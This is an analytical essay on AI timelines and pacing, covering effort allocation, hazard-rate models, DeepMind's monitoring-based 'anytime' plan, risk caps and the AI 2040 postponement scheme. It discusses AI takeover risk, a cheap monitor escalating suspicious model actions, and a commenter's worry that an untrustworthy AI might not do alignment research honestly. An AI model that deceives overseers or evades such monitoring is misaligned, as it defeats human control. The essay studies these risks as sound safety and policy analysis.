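In median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the soon case was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, and today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to the soon case. The later case would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and by 10 gives 3.3, so an extra unit of work was worth about three times as much in the soon case.

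This first model assumes that work done today attracts no further work. The second assumes the other extreme, that effort grows exponentially from past work, so adding 1% today leaves the total 1% higher from then on. The value of work on each case then depends only on the case's probability and the amount of past work on it. The researchers' median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. Work on the later case is therefore about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early case.

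Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the models and concluded that neither case was better by orders of magnitude, with a weak preference for putting more effort into the soon case. A weak preference is right, because the first model gives a ratio of 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every input and 153 with the highest. The answer could also change if returns are not logarithmic.

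Cotton-Barratt also gave a psychological reason to expect people to neglect early arrival. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for something with a 1% chance of happening will usually look foolish afterwards.

The soon case, which ends in 2035, no longer looks so unlikely. If the two cases were now equally probable and nothing else had changed, the first model would give 15 and the second 3, both in favour of the soon case. But far more people work on early arrival today than in 2015, which lowers both figures by an unknown amount.

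### Ord's argument for spreading effort

In *Broad Timelines*, twelve years after the first essay, Ord argues that people should spread their effort over several kinds of plan because the arrival date is deeply uncertain. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us, when only crude and hurried responses will be possible, so planners cannot count on learning the date before they choose. Plans also take different amounts of time to take effect. A company can add a safety filter in months, a book needs about five years to have an effect, and a new field of research may need ten, so no single kind of plan suits every credible date.

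Ord anticipates that a minister who hears that the experts don't know may feel free to assume the most convenient date. In his example, a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't erupt just because that outcome is also credible. Ord extended the example in the July interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. If the eruption is a year away, the town has time only for an evacuation plan. If it is ten years away, the town could also build earthworks to divert the lava, but it will miss that chance if it spends those years only on evacuation plans.

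The argument for dividing the town's effort also depends on diminishing returns. The first evacuation planner achieves much more than the hundredth. If every unit of effort did as much good as the one before it, the town should put everything into whichever project had the higher expected value, however uncertain the date.

Ord recommends hedging towards early arrival by giving the early case more effort than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared and fewer people would have worked on the problem. Someone who joins in 2030 can help with an arrival in 2040 but not with one in 2028. Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge far too little. He suspects that AI safety specialists already hedge strongly and may even have gone beyond hedging to betting on an early date.

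The argument for slow projects is that their effects compound. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity. By 2026 it had more than 10,000 members. When Allan Dafoe told Ord about "AI governance" around 2016, Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. A field or training programme founded today would contribute little by 2028, but by 2038 it might have supplied many of the people working on the problem.

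Planners also cannot leave such projects until late arrival looks certain. If a field grows by 20% a year, starting it five years later makes it 60% smaller at every later date.

The chance of finishing too late often reduces a project's expected value less than people expect. Ord gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within the five years a book needs, so writing one keeps about 80% of its expected value, though he once thought there was no time to write another. If somebody's best option before considering AI takes five to ten years to produce results, Ord guesses that it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI. The comparison also has to include the extra value of doing quick work while few people are doing it, which Ord thinks sometimes matters more than the chance of being too late.

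### A worked example

Suppose early arrival has a 30% chance and late arrival 70%. A planner spends a share x of all effort on the early case and the rest on the late one. Returns are logarithmic, and effort counts double if arrival is early. The planner wants the largest value of

0.3 × 2 × ln x + 0.7 × ln(1 − x)

At the best split, moving a little effort from one case to the other gains nothing, so 0.6 ÷ x = 0.7 ÷ (1 − x). The solution is x = 0.6 ÷ 1.3, or about 46%. With a probability p of early arrival and a leverage k, meaning how much more the effort counts in the early case, the general rule is

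x = kp ÷ (kp + 1 − p)

| Chance of early arrival | Effort counts half | Counts the same | Counts double | Counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 36% |
| 30% | 18% | 30% | 46% | 68% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 70% | 54% | 70% | 82% | 92% |

When effort counts equally in both cases, the best share equals the probability. The hedge is the amount above that probability, which is 16 percentage points in the example.

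"Counts double" here means that a given percentage increase in early effort does twice as much good. If people working on the early case instead got twice as much done per hour, the best share would stay at 30%, because ln(2x) is ln(x) plus a constant.

An error of a few percentage points in the split hardly matters. Spending 30% of effort on the early case instead of 46% does as much damage as wasting about 6% of all effort, while spending 90% does as much as wasting 45%. Planners can therefore use rough estimates of p and k, but they need much better evidence to bet nearly everything on one date.

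The example leaves out people who will join later. If newcomers would add as much effort before a late arrival as everyone supplies today, the best share of today's effort for the early case rises from 46% to 92%, because the late case will get help anyway. Cotton-Barratt's first model uses this reasoning. But if effort put into slow projects today also grows fivefold before a late arrival, as it would at 20% a year for nine years, the share falls back to 55%. Much of the disagreement between people who favour quick work and people who favour slow work is over how much effort newcomers will add and how much the effort put into slow projects will grow, both of which are hard to measure.

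Leverage also differs from person to person. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. It measures leverage as how much a person can reduce the risk of an AI takeover, multiplied by how good the future would be without one. One of its two authors estimated that such a future would be worth about 30% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, and the other estimated about 50% more, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Someone would therefore have to reduce the risk by 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in the 2027 case to have the same leverage.

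Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start at once meet this condition. Funders probably don't, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. So k may be above 1 for a researcher and below 1 for a foundation that assigns the same probabilities. For work on improving the future once humanity has avoided a takeover, Forethought favours arrival dates more than ten years away. Both authors said the 2027 case could have come first if they had made the estimates on a different day.

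### Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach

Some measures are useful whenever AI arrives, which removes part of the choice between preparing for early and late arrival. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for AI as capable as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It describes the date as highly uncertain but 2030 as plausible, and therefore takes an "anytime" approach, using measures that engineers could put in place quickly if needed.

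In practice this means measures that fit the way companies already build AI. For example, a monitoring system that uses little compute checks everything a model does and passes the most suspicious cases to a slower, more careful review. The plan leaves out foundational research that might make AI safer still but could take many years.

The approach assumes that advanced AI will come from today's methods, which combine growing amounts of computing power and data with learning, search and better algorithms. Shah and colleagues consider two ways this assumption could fail. If the methods stop improving, much of the work loses its relevance, but much of the danger also disappears. If a different method replaces them, many of the measures will no longer fit and the company will have to rethink its approach from the start. They see no mature rival to today's methods, though they admit that this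 doesn't settle whether the assumption will hold.

The plan's evidence for continued progress extends only to 2030. A new method of building AI would have far more time to appear over the following ten years, and an anytime measure is ready on any date only for the kind of AI its designers had in mind. The plan therefore covers early arrival better than late arrival.

The company has since moved further towards the early case. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still recommend the 2025 paper as the best account of their team's overall vision, but describe the team as "fully in the midgame". The team used to favour conceptual work that might apply even to superintelligence, and avoided immediate priorities for Gemini, Google's main AI model. It now works closely with the Gemini teams on aligning current models, partly because near-future versions of Gemini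 may drive AI research and lessons from today's models will probably carry over to them. This is a reasonable choice for a team with direct access to a leading model, but if every company made it, slow foundational work would depend on universities and independent researchers.

### One person is not a portfolio

A foundation can divide its budget 46 to 54 between early and late arrival, but a researcher can't spend 46% of a career preparing for 2028. According to Wiblin's summary of the July interview, Ord suggests that each person specialise in one horizon, so that the group as a whole covers the range. It is a mistake to treat the chosen date as certain and encourage everyone else to make the same bet.

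Under logarithmic returns, a newcomer should choose work based on what the group lacks. If 70 of 100 people already work on early arrival and the best share is 46%, the next fifty or so recruits should all prepare for late arrival, even those who expect AI soon. Personal fit also matters. According to Forethought, recruiting school and university students is worth much less if AI research is automated by 2027, while detailed plans that use existing techniques are worth most in that case.

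Ord says it is hard to know how everyone's effort is divided, and if everyone reacts to the same impression of a gap, they will overfill it. Preparing too much for early arrival is a partly reversible mistake, because the research community it creates can turn to other problems if AI arrives late, but a field that starts too late cannot recover the lost years.

### Leaving the slow work to AI

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a LessWrong post of April 2025, argues that today's slow research projects can be useful even if an AI workforce could soon do in weeks what would take people decades. People will need to instruct future AI systems, and can direct them better along a line of research that humans already partly understand. Even a hopelessly incomplete theory could then be useful, because without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about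 what to study.

Commenters objected that the companies with the most computing power may ignore a research programme that their leaders don't respect. They also warned that half-finished work could mislead the AI if it points the wrong way, and that an untrustworthy AI may not do the research honestly. One commenter thought short timelines still made long-horizon research about ten times less useful, and suspected that researchers liked the argument because it justified what they were already doing.

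The objection is strongest against projects that mainly need skilled labour. One commenter recommended postponing engineering-heavy work until engineering becomes cheap, and Forethought expects that funders may later be able to hire as many AI workers as they can pay for, which is a reason to save some money. The objection is much weaker against projects that need calendar time. Another commenter compared these to ageing research, where scientists must follow people for decades and AI can only analyse the data they have collected. Trust between governments and experienced public institutions also take years to build.

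In the worked example, if AI labour halves the value of today's work on the late case, the best share of effort for early arrival rises from 46% to 63%, which leaves more than a third for late arrival.

### After the acceleration of 2026

Late arrival may have become less likely. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, and two months later described them as "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many experts who had been sceptical of early dates in 2025 suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself.

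Ord's median was still 2038 in July, before METR's report on Anthropic, although he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. The allocation rule gives a better reason to keep funding the late case. If the chance of early arrival doubles from 30% to 60%, the best share for the early case rises from 46% to 75%. At 80% it is 89%. The late case loses most of its funding, and what remains should go to projects with unusually large payoffs. A slow project with a 20% chance of coming too late has to be only 1.25 times as valuable as a quick one to be worth choosing, but this rises to 2.5 times at a 60% chance and five times at 80%.

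Opinion has also changed direction twice since the start of 2025. A foundation can adjust its new grants each time, but someone founding a research field can't change plans each time, because a ten-year project will never finish if its founders abandon it whenever the median forecast moves.

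## Whether slower progress lowers the total risk

Slower AI development would give ten-year projects more of the time they need. It would also leave the world exposed to existing dangers for longer. Whether it lowers the total risk depends on how much of that risk grows with time and on what people do with the extra years.

### State risk, step risk and the hazard rate

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom separated state risk from step risk. A state risk builds up for as long as a dangerous situation lasts. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example: unless people can deflect them, one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from making a transition and doesn't depend on how long the transition takes. The usual technological example is creating the first superintelligence. If the design has a fatal flaw, building it over ten years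 instead of five makes it no safer, unless somebody uses the extra time to find the flaw.

AI can pose both kinds of risk. A model already in use might do serious harm in any given month, and training a stronger one brings a new danger that nobody has tested for.

To add the two together, researchers use the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The sum of the hazard over a whole period is the cumulative hazard, H. Each short stretch of time multiplies the chance of survival by a number slightly below 1, and the product over the whole period is e^(−H). The probability of catastrophe is therefore

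P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of 1.386. Anders Sandberg's essay *Survivorship curves and existential risk* treats a transition as an impulse of hazard that arrives all at once, so a step risk adds directly to H.

### What the extra time has to achieve

Suppose technology passes through a series of levels, F. At each level the state hazard is h(F) per year, and each unit of progress adds a step hazard of k(F). If the world spends t′(F) years on each unit of progress, then

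H = ∫ h(F) · t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Speed appears only in the first term. Halving the speed of progress doubles t′, and therefore the state risk, but doesn't change the step risk.

In an illustrative case, the background hazard is 0.2% a year, a dangerous transition is 20 years away, and the transition itself adds a step hazard of 0.5. The total hazard H is then 0.04 + 0.5 = 0.54, which means a 42% chance of catastrophe. At half the speed, the transition is 40 years away, H is 0.58, and the chance rises to 44%. But if safety research shrinks the step hazard by 5% a year during the 20 extra years, the step hazard falls to 0.18 and the chance of catastrophe drops to 23%.

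Another year of waiting lowers the total as long as

rate of safety progress × step hazard still ahead > background hazard

At first, waiting lowers the step hazard by 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points a year, against a background danger of 0.2% a year. The two rates become equal when the step hazard has fallen to 0.04, which takes about 51 years. After that, waiting adds more danger than it removes, provided that a successful transition would end the background danger. Damon Binder studied the same trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to take.

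### Growth as a way out of danger

The background hazard in that example is constant. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) lets it depend on the level of technology. In the paper's simplest model, the world moves through a fixed sequence of technologies, some more dangerous than others, and only the speed varies.

If the hazard never falls towards zero, H grows without limit and a catastrophe is certain eventually. If it falls fast enough, H is finite, and moving faster reduces it because the world spends less time at each dangerous level. A sudden jump ahead removes the risk of the stages it skips. In one numerical example, the hazard today is 0.1% a year and rising by 2% a year. Jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from 65%. Stopping progress for good is the worst choice in this model, since the present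 hazard then continues forever. Returning to the technology of 1924 would not help either, because people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard eventually falls because safety is a luxury. In a poor society, extra consumption is worth so much that people accept dangerous technologies. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. Risk first rises and then falls, as pollution does on the "environmental Kuznets curve". In the simulation, the fall begins around 2049.

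This depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. In the model, the value of an extra unit is proportional to consumption raised to the power −γ. With γ = 1.5, as in the simulation, doubling someone's consumption cuts that value to just over a third of what it was. If γ is 1 or less, spending on safety grows too slowly and catastrophe is certain. Long-term survival also requires fast growth. With the simulation's other settings unchanged, the chance of survival would fall to zero if technology advanced linearly instead of exponentially.

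The case for speed is weaker for step risk. Suppose the hazard from new technology is proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, ζ. At ζ = 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard for half as long, so the total risk stays the same. At ζ = 2, doubling the speed quadruples the hazard for half as long, so the total doubles. But people might respond to faster development by spending more on safety. In the simulated economy, once people have begun to spend on safety, a brief acceleration lowers the risk for any ζ below 5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this result depends on protection that covers many experiments at once, such as testing wastewater for new germs. It doesn't hold for safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

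In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog's essay on the paper, the best rate can be finite if hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, but it stays above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all".

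The result concerns all technology speeding up or slowing down together, so it has little bearing on slowing AI while vaccines and other defences continue to advance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of how unbalanced acceleration can raise the risk. Dangerous technology grows as (1 + t)^k, while protection that depends only on the passage of time shrinks the hazard by a factor of (1 + t)^2. With k = 0.5, H is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. With k = 1.5, the hazard falls too slowly, so H is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Treaties and inspections resemble the protection in this example because faster research barely speeds them up.

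Readers raised similar doubts about a 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. The researcher Carl Shulman commented that fear of being conquered can drive countries to spend on dangerous technology however rich they are. Another reader cited Wei Dai's argument that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and gets less effort, so slower growth leaves more time to work out how to make AGI safe. Both objections challenge the assumption that policy is close to the best available. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their conclusion, and competition between AI companies and between countries makes such a failure easy to imagine.

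### If the dangerous period never ends

Sagan called the present a "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by safety for civilisations that survive it. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that this safety will come, and argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that without it, reducing risk now is worth far less than people concerned about existential risk tend to assume.

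In the basic version, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

v · (1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% a century, the expected value of the future is only four times the value of one century, v. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds f · v, so even eliminating it adds only v. The gain doesn't depend on the starting risk. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%, because people who survive a more dangerous century can also expect a shorter future.

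The value of reducing this century's risk rises steeply if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. The table applies Thorstad's formula to an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, with results in multiples of the value of one century.

| Dangerous centuries, including this one | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 200 |
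| 2 | 1.6 | 160 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 27 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| No end | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Thorstad thinks a short dangerous period followed by lasting safety is unlikely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer their curve as an economic reason to expect this pattern, and believe their 2024 model withstands his criticism of an earlier draft.

If Thorstad is right, a pause that lowers AI risk is still valuable. A tenth of a century of human life is a great deal by ordinary standards, and people alive today would be among those the pause saved. But planners could no longer justify almost any sacrifice by pointing to the millions of years at stake, and they would have to give more weight to the harm a pause does to people in the meantime.

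### Bostrom's case for a short delay

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) focuses on that harm. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who is considering a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and without superintelligence everyone now alive will die within decades. Superintelligence might lead to medicine that stops ageing.

Suppose people have 40 years left on average, but would have 1,400 if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. An immediate launch with a probability x of killing everyone increases their life expectancy if

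(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting can be better still if safety research makes the launch less dangerous. In Bostrom's model, the best delay is usually less than ten years, and it is longer only if the starting risk is very high and safety progress is slow. A long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast, and any wait is pointless if progress is very slow.

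The earlier inequality explains why the delays are so short. Bostrom judges the launch by the interests of people who already exist, so the background hazard includes their ordinary deaths. If those people have 40 years left on average, that hazard is 2.5% a year. The next table simplifies the calculation. It starts from the same step hazard of 0.5 (a 39% risk) and compares the two background hazards.

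| Yearly rate at which safety work shrinks the step hazard | Best wait, counting only catastrophes (0.2% a year) | Best wait, counting ordinary deaths (2.5% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92 years | None |
| 5% | 51 years | None |
| 20% | 20 years | 7 years |
| 50% | 10 years | 5 years |

Two people can therefore agree on every fact about AI and differ by half a century on when to build it, because one wants to save as many living people as possible and the other wants humanity to survive. In the preface to a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he had also planned to analyse the timing that minimises existential risk, but left it for later work that "might never get done". In 2003 he argued that, if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

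For many settings of its model, Bostrom's 2026 paper recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The paper is therefore less one-sided than the mathematician Olle Häggström suggests in *Full speed ahead*, where he reads it as a case for rushing ahead and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

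### A cap on danger and a limit on delay

A government that wanted to slow AI would have to write rules before it knew how fast safety research would progress. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan examines rules that combine a cap on the monthly hazard of losing control of AI with a limit on how late any milestone may arrive. The rules limit lateness because a rival could take the lead if the delay lasted too long.

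The model covers the period from the Automated Coder to TED-AI, the system that beats top human experts at virtually everything. Most inputs either come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project or are Gan's own illustrations.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% |
| Permitted delay | 12 months |
| Cap on hazard, three companies together | 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% per company |
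| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months |
| Use of computing power at full speed | 50% capability research, 5% safety research, 45% customers |

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the hazard of every later model:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) · e^(−S)

The hazard halves each time S increases by 0.69. At full speed, safety knowledge grows too slowly to stop the hazard from rising. It starts at 0.0047 a month, passes the cap after 13 months and ends at 1.20 a month. Three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, when AI is improving fastest.

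Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap. To bring the hazard down to the cap, safety knowledge, S, must reach ln 57, or about 4.05, which is 5.8 halvings. With all computing power devoted to safety, one halving takes 2.9 months. Because of diminishing returns, twenty times the usual computing power makes the research only 2.7 times as fast. Gaining the required knowledge therefore takes at least 17.2 months.

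The 18 months at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay give 30 months. If safety research is less productive than Gan assumes, it will take longer than 17.2 months, and it will take more than 30 if productivity is below about 0.57 (17.2 ÷ 30) of the assumed value. Below that level, no rule can satisfy both promises. Pausing, slowing down or reordering the research doesn't help, because the knowledge has to exist by the end. Even above 0.57, success isn't guaranteed, since a company that devotes all its resources to safety never builds the final model.

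### Learning first and developing later

Gan's proposed policy comes close to this limit. For the first 12 months, the company stops improving its models and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the original 18-month development path, a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the same capability research takes 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, leaving 87.5% for safety.

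This policy meets both commitments as long as productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. The chance of catastrophe is 8% at 0.69 and 2% at the full assumed value. Customers get no AI services for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least the assumed value, a version with 7.5 months of learning would reduce that loss to 4.1%, but the chance of catastrophe would be 8%. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the assumed value, nobody knows whether some other policy would work.

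The policy of learning first relies on early safety research still being useful for much stronger models. If half the knowledge becomes obsolete, research must be 1.07 times as productive as assumed for the policy to work, so it fails even if the original estimate was right. Researchers who study today's models in the hope of controlling later ones rely on the same assumption.

Gan's model also differs from Bostrom's on when to pause. A 12-month pause at the beginning that transfers capability researchers' computing power to safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. A later pause protects less of the remaining development, and a more dangerous model is in use during the pause. Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half the early knowledge is lost. The best pause then starts after nine months and leaves a 27% risk instead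 of 30%. The two results are compatible in principle, because Bostrom's pause comes before full deployment, and a system that few people use may be safer than the widely used models in Gan's calculation.

Slowing down without learning anything is usually harmful, as the formula for state and step risk predicts. If safety research achieves nothing, cutting capability research to 7.7% of computing power stretches the period to 30 months and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. But a complete 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points, because the early model is fairly safe and computing power builds up during the pause, so the company then spends less time at the dangerous levels. This benefit would shrink or disappear if faster steps were more dangerous than slower ones, as they are when ζ is above 1 in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

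A monthly cap can also leave the total risk high. A hazard that stayed exactly at 0.0492 for 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. When safety research is weak, the cap can even raise the total risk, because the company has to spend so long at each level. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the version Gan simulated delays development by 25 months and raises the total risk from 75% to 82%. This assumes that weaker safety research leaves the full-speed risk at 75%. If it raises the full-speed risk to 93.5%, the cap lowers the total risk to 88%, but the delay grows to almost 33 months.

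### Numbers that nobody has measured

Gan describes the inputs as judgements, including the assumed productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan based this figure on the AI Futures Project's guess that outside assessors with the power to cap each company's risk could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated this arrangement as a 12-month pause at the start and calculated that, to achieve that reduction, a month of research at the usual 5% share would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

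The 75% is also much higher than most other estimates. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10% for comparable outcomes. Rerunning the model with these figures does not change the limits of 0.57 and 0.69, because Gan sets the cap at whatever level uses up the 12 months of delay. A lower starting risk therefore comes with a stricter cap, and the final hazard is still 57 times too high.

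If a government kept the original cap instead, a lower starting risk would make both promises much easier to keep. The last two columns of the table show the difference, calculated by extending Gan's formulas.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Gan's matching cap, per month | Risk left by learning first, at a productivity of 0.69 | Lowest workable productivity if the cap stays at 0.0492 |
|---|---|---|---|
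| 75% | 0.0492 | 8% | 0.57 |
| 25% | 0.0102 | 1.7% | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.0037 | 0.6% | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.0018 | 0.3% | 0.11 |

The values in the last column are lower bounds for any policy, and a practical policy would need somewhat more. Still, at a starting risk of 10%, a government could keep the original cap and the 12-month limit even if safety research were far less productive than Gan assumes.

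To enforce any of these caps, assessors would have to estimate the hazard of a particular model in a particular month. METR could not confirm that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk. The caps also differ by a factor of 13 depending on whether the starting risk is 75% or 10%.

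## Plans to postpone superintelligence

Gan's rules limit a delay to twelve months, in case a rival takes the lead. A country that wants a ten-year delay has to persuade its rival to wait too. In AI 2040, the most detailed plan of this kind, the United States and China agree to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its authors don't think people can prevent superintelligence for good, but they think people can slow it down until the world is ready.

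### The schedule of AI 2040

The table follows the scenario's main branch, as summarised in Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) and *A short summary of AI 2040*. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and contributed some of the scenario's text.

| Time | What happens | What decides the date |
|---|---|---|
| 2028–2029 | AI dominates the US presidential election, and the new president makes a deal with China | The election calendar and political will |
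| 2029–2030 | Both countries declare their AI chips, stop training new models and set up inspections | How soon the monitoring equipment is ready |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes under a shared limit on capability, which both countries raise together | Whether the next level looks safe |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at the level of top human experts | AI reaching that level |
| About 2040 | Governments give AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows | Very high confidence in alignment |

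Only the election has a fixed date. Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment needs one to two years of work, and every later step depends on a condition being met. The year 2040 is the authors' guess at when researchers will have solved alignment. If they haven't by then, the pause can continue indefinitely, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo. Alexander adds that even after the handover, if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, people should give them that time.

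When a reader doubted the schedule, the AI Futures Project named two assumptions behind it. The first is that safety measures will be good enough for AI up to the level of top experts. If they aren't, development has to pause earlier, at a lower level of capability. The second is that researchers will then solve alignment within a couple of years. If they need longer, the scenario stays much the same but takes more years.

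Kokotajlo suspects that a decade would be too short for human researchers alone to finish the research. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs, each thinking 100 times faster than a person, could finish it in a few years. In five years, each AI could do 500 years of thinking, which would help even if the research has to be done in order. Experiments on large models would speed up much less, because they depend on computing power.

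The start of the schedule is harder to move than the end, because the pause can be extended by as many years as alignment needs, but an agreement signed after an intelligence explosion is worthless. In July, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, so a deal in 2029 was already late by that forecast. By November, the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Such a system might be more than a year old when the president elected in 2028 takes office in January 2029.

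Turchin's argument with his readers about printing dates has come up again. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that the researcher Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, recommended removing all the dates because people would fixate on 2040 and ignore the details. Mowshowitz replied that nobody can tell such a story properly without dates, and that critics would have mocked the plan for omitting them. According to Alexander, the authors asked him to stress that the plan is provisional, and that they will recommend going slower or faster if the evidence changes.

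### Four limits on delay

Alexander gives four reasons why people can't postpone superintelligence indefinitely: the agreement may collapse, a hidden project may catch up, better technology will make cheating easier, and other dangers will accumulate in the meantime. He concludes that the delay should last a decade or two, at most a few decades.

His examples of collapse come from nuclear arms control. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) dates from 1991. Russia suspended its successor, New START, in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The Iran nuclear deal took effect in January 2016, and the United States left it in May 2018. These cases suggest that an agreement could last anywhere from two years to about thirty. The cases differ, however, since New START allowed only one extension and was due to end in 2026 unless Russia and the United States negotiated a replacement.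 The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also relies on inspectors, has been in force since 1970, although North Korea withdrew in 2003.

An AI agreement might last longer than these precedents suggest. Kokotajlo argues in the interview that a country's own AI is far more likely to turn on it than its own nuclear weapons are to explode by accident, so each side has a selfish reason to hold back. But *AI 2040* estimates a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*.

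If the risk is constant from year to year, that is about 6.5% a year. The deal then has an even chance of lasting 10.6 years, a 27% chance of lasting twenty and a 4% chance of lasting fifty. Anyone who wanted a 90% chance of finishing before it failed would have about nineteen months. Eli Lifland, a co-author, puts the risk at 35–40% in the first five years. If both estimates are right, most of the risk of failure comes early, and a deal that has survived five years has a good chance of surviving another five.

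Hidden computing power limits how long a deal can postpone superintelligence, and that limit depends on how close AI already is to superintelligence when the deal begins. Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. In the scenario's branch about a secret Chinese project, the project has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. AI research worldwide uses the equivalent of about 100 million H100s at the start of 2029, or 200 times as many.

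In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson cites Plan A's estimate that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By the same rule, having less computing power would make the hidden project about 40 times slower than open research. The hidden project would need more than thirteen years if open research was four months from superintelligence when the deal began, but less than three and a half if it was one month away. Alexander's estimate of "north of a decade" therefore depends on governments stopping early enough.

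Published research would help the hidden project, while worn-out chips would slow it down. One commenter thought most such chips fail after about five years. The authors also expect that by 2040 lie detectors and better monitoring will let both countries rule out secret projects, which would remove this limit.

Better technology limits how long an agreement can be enforced, even if nobody hides any existing chips. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes a million chips today and that inspectors can't reliably find clusters of fewer than a thousand. The agreement would become unenforceable once progress had cut the requirement a thousandfold. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that hardware and software each improve by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. At those rates, the two together would cut the requirement a thousandfold in 5 to 7.5 years. If governments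 stopped software progress completely, hardware alone would do so in 10 to 15 years. For the agreement to last thirty years, combined progress would have to slow to tenfold per decade, so Alexander's "few decades" depends on slowing both.

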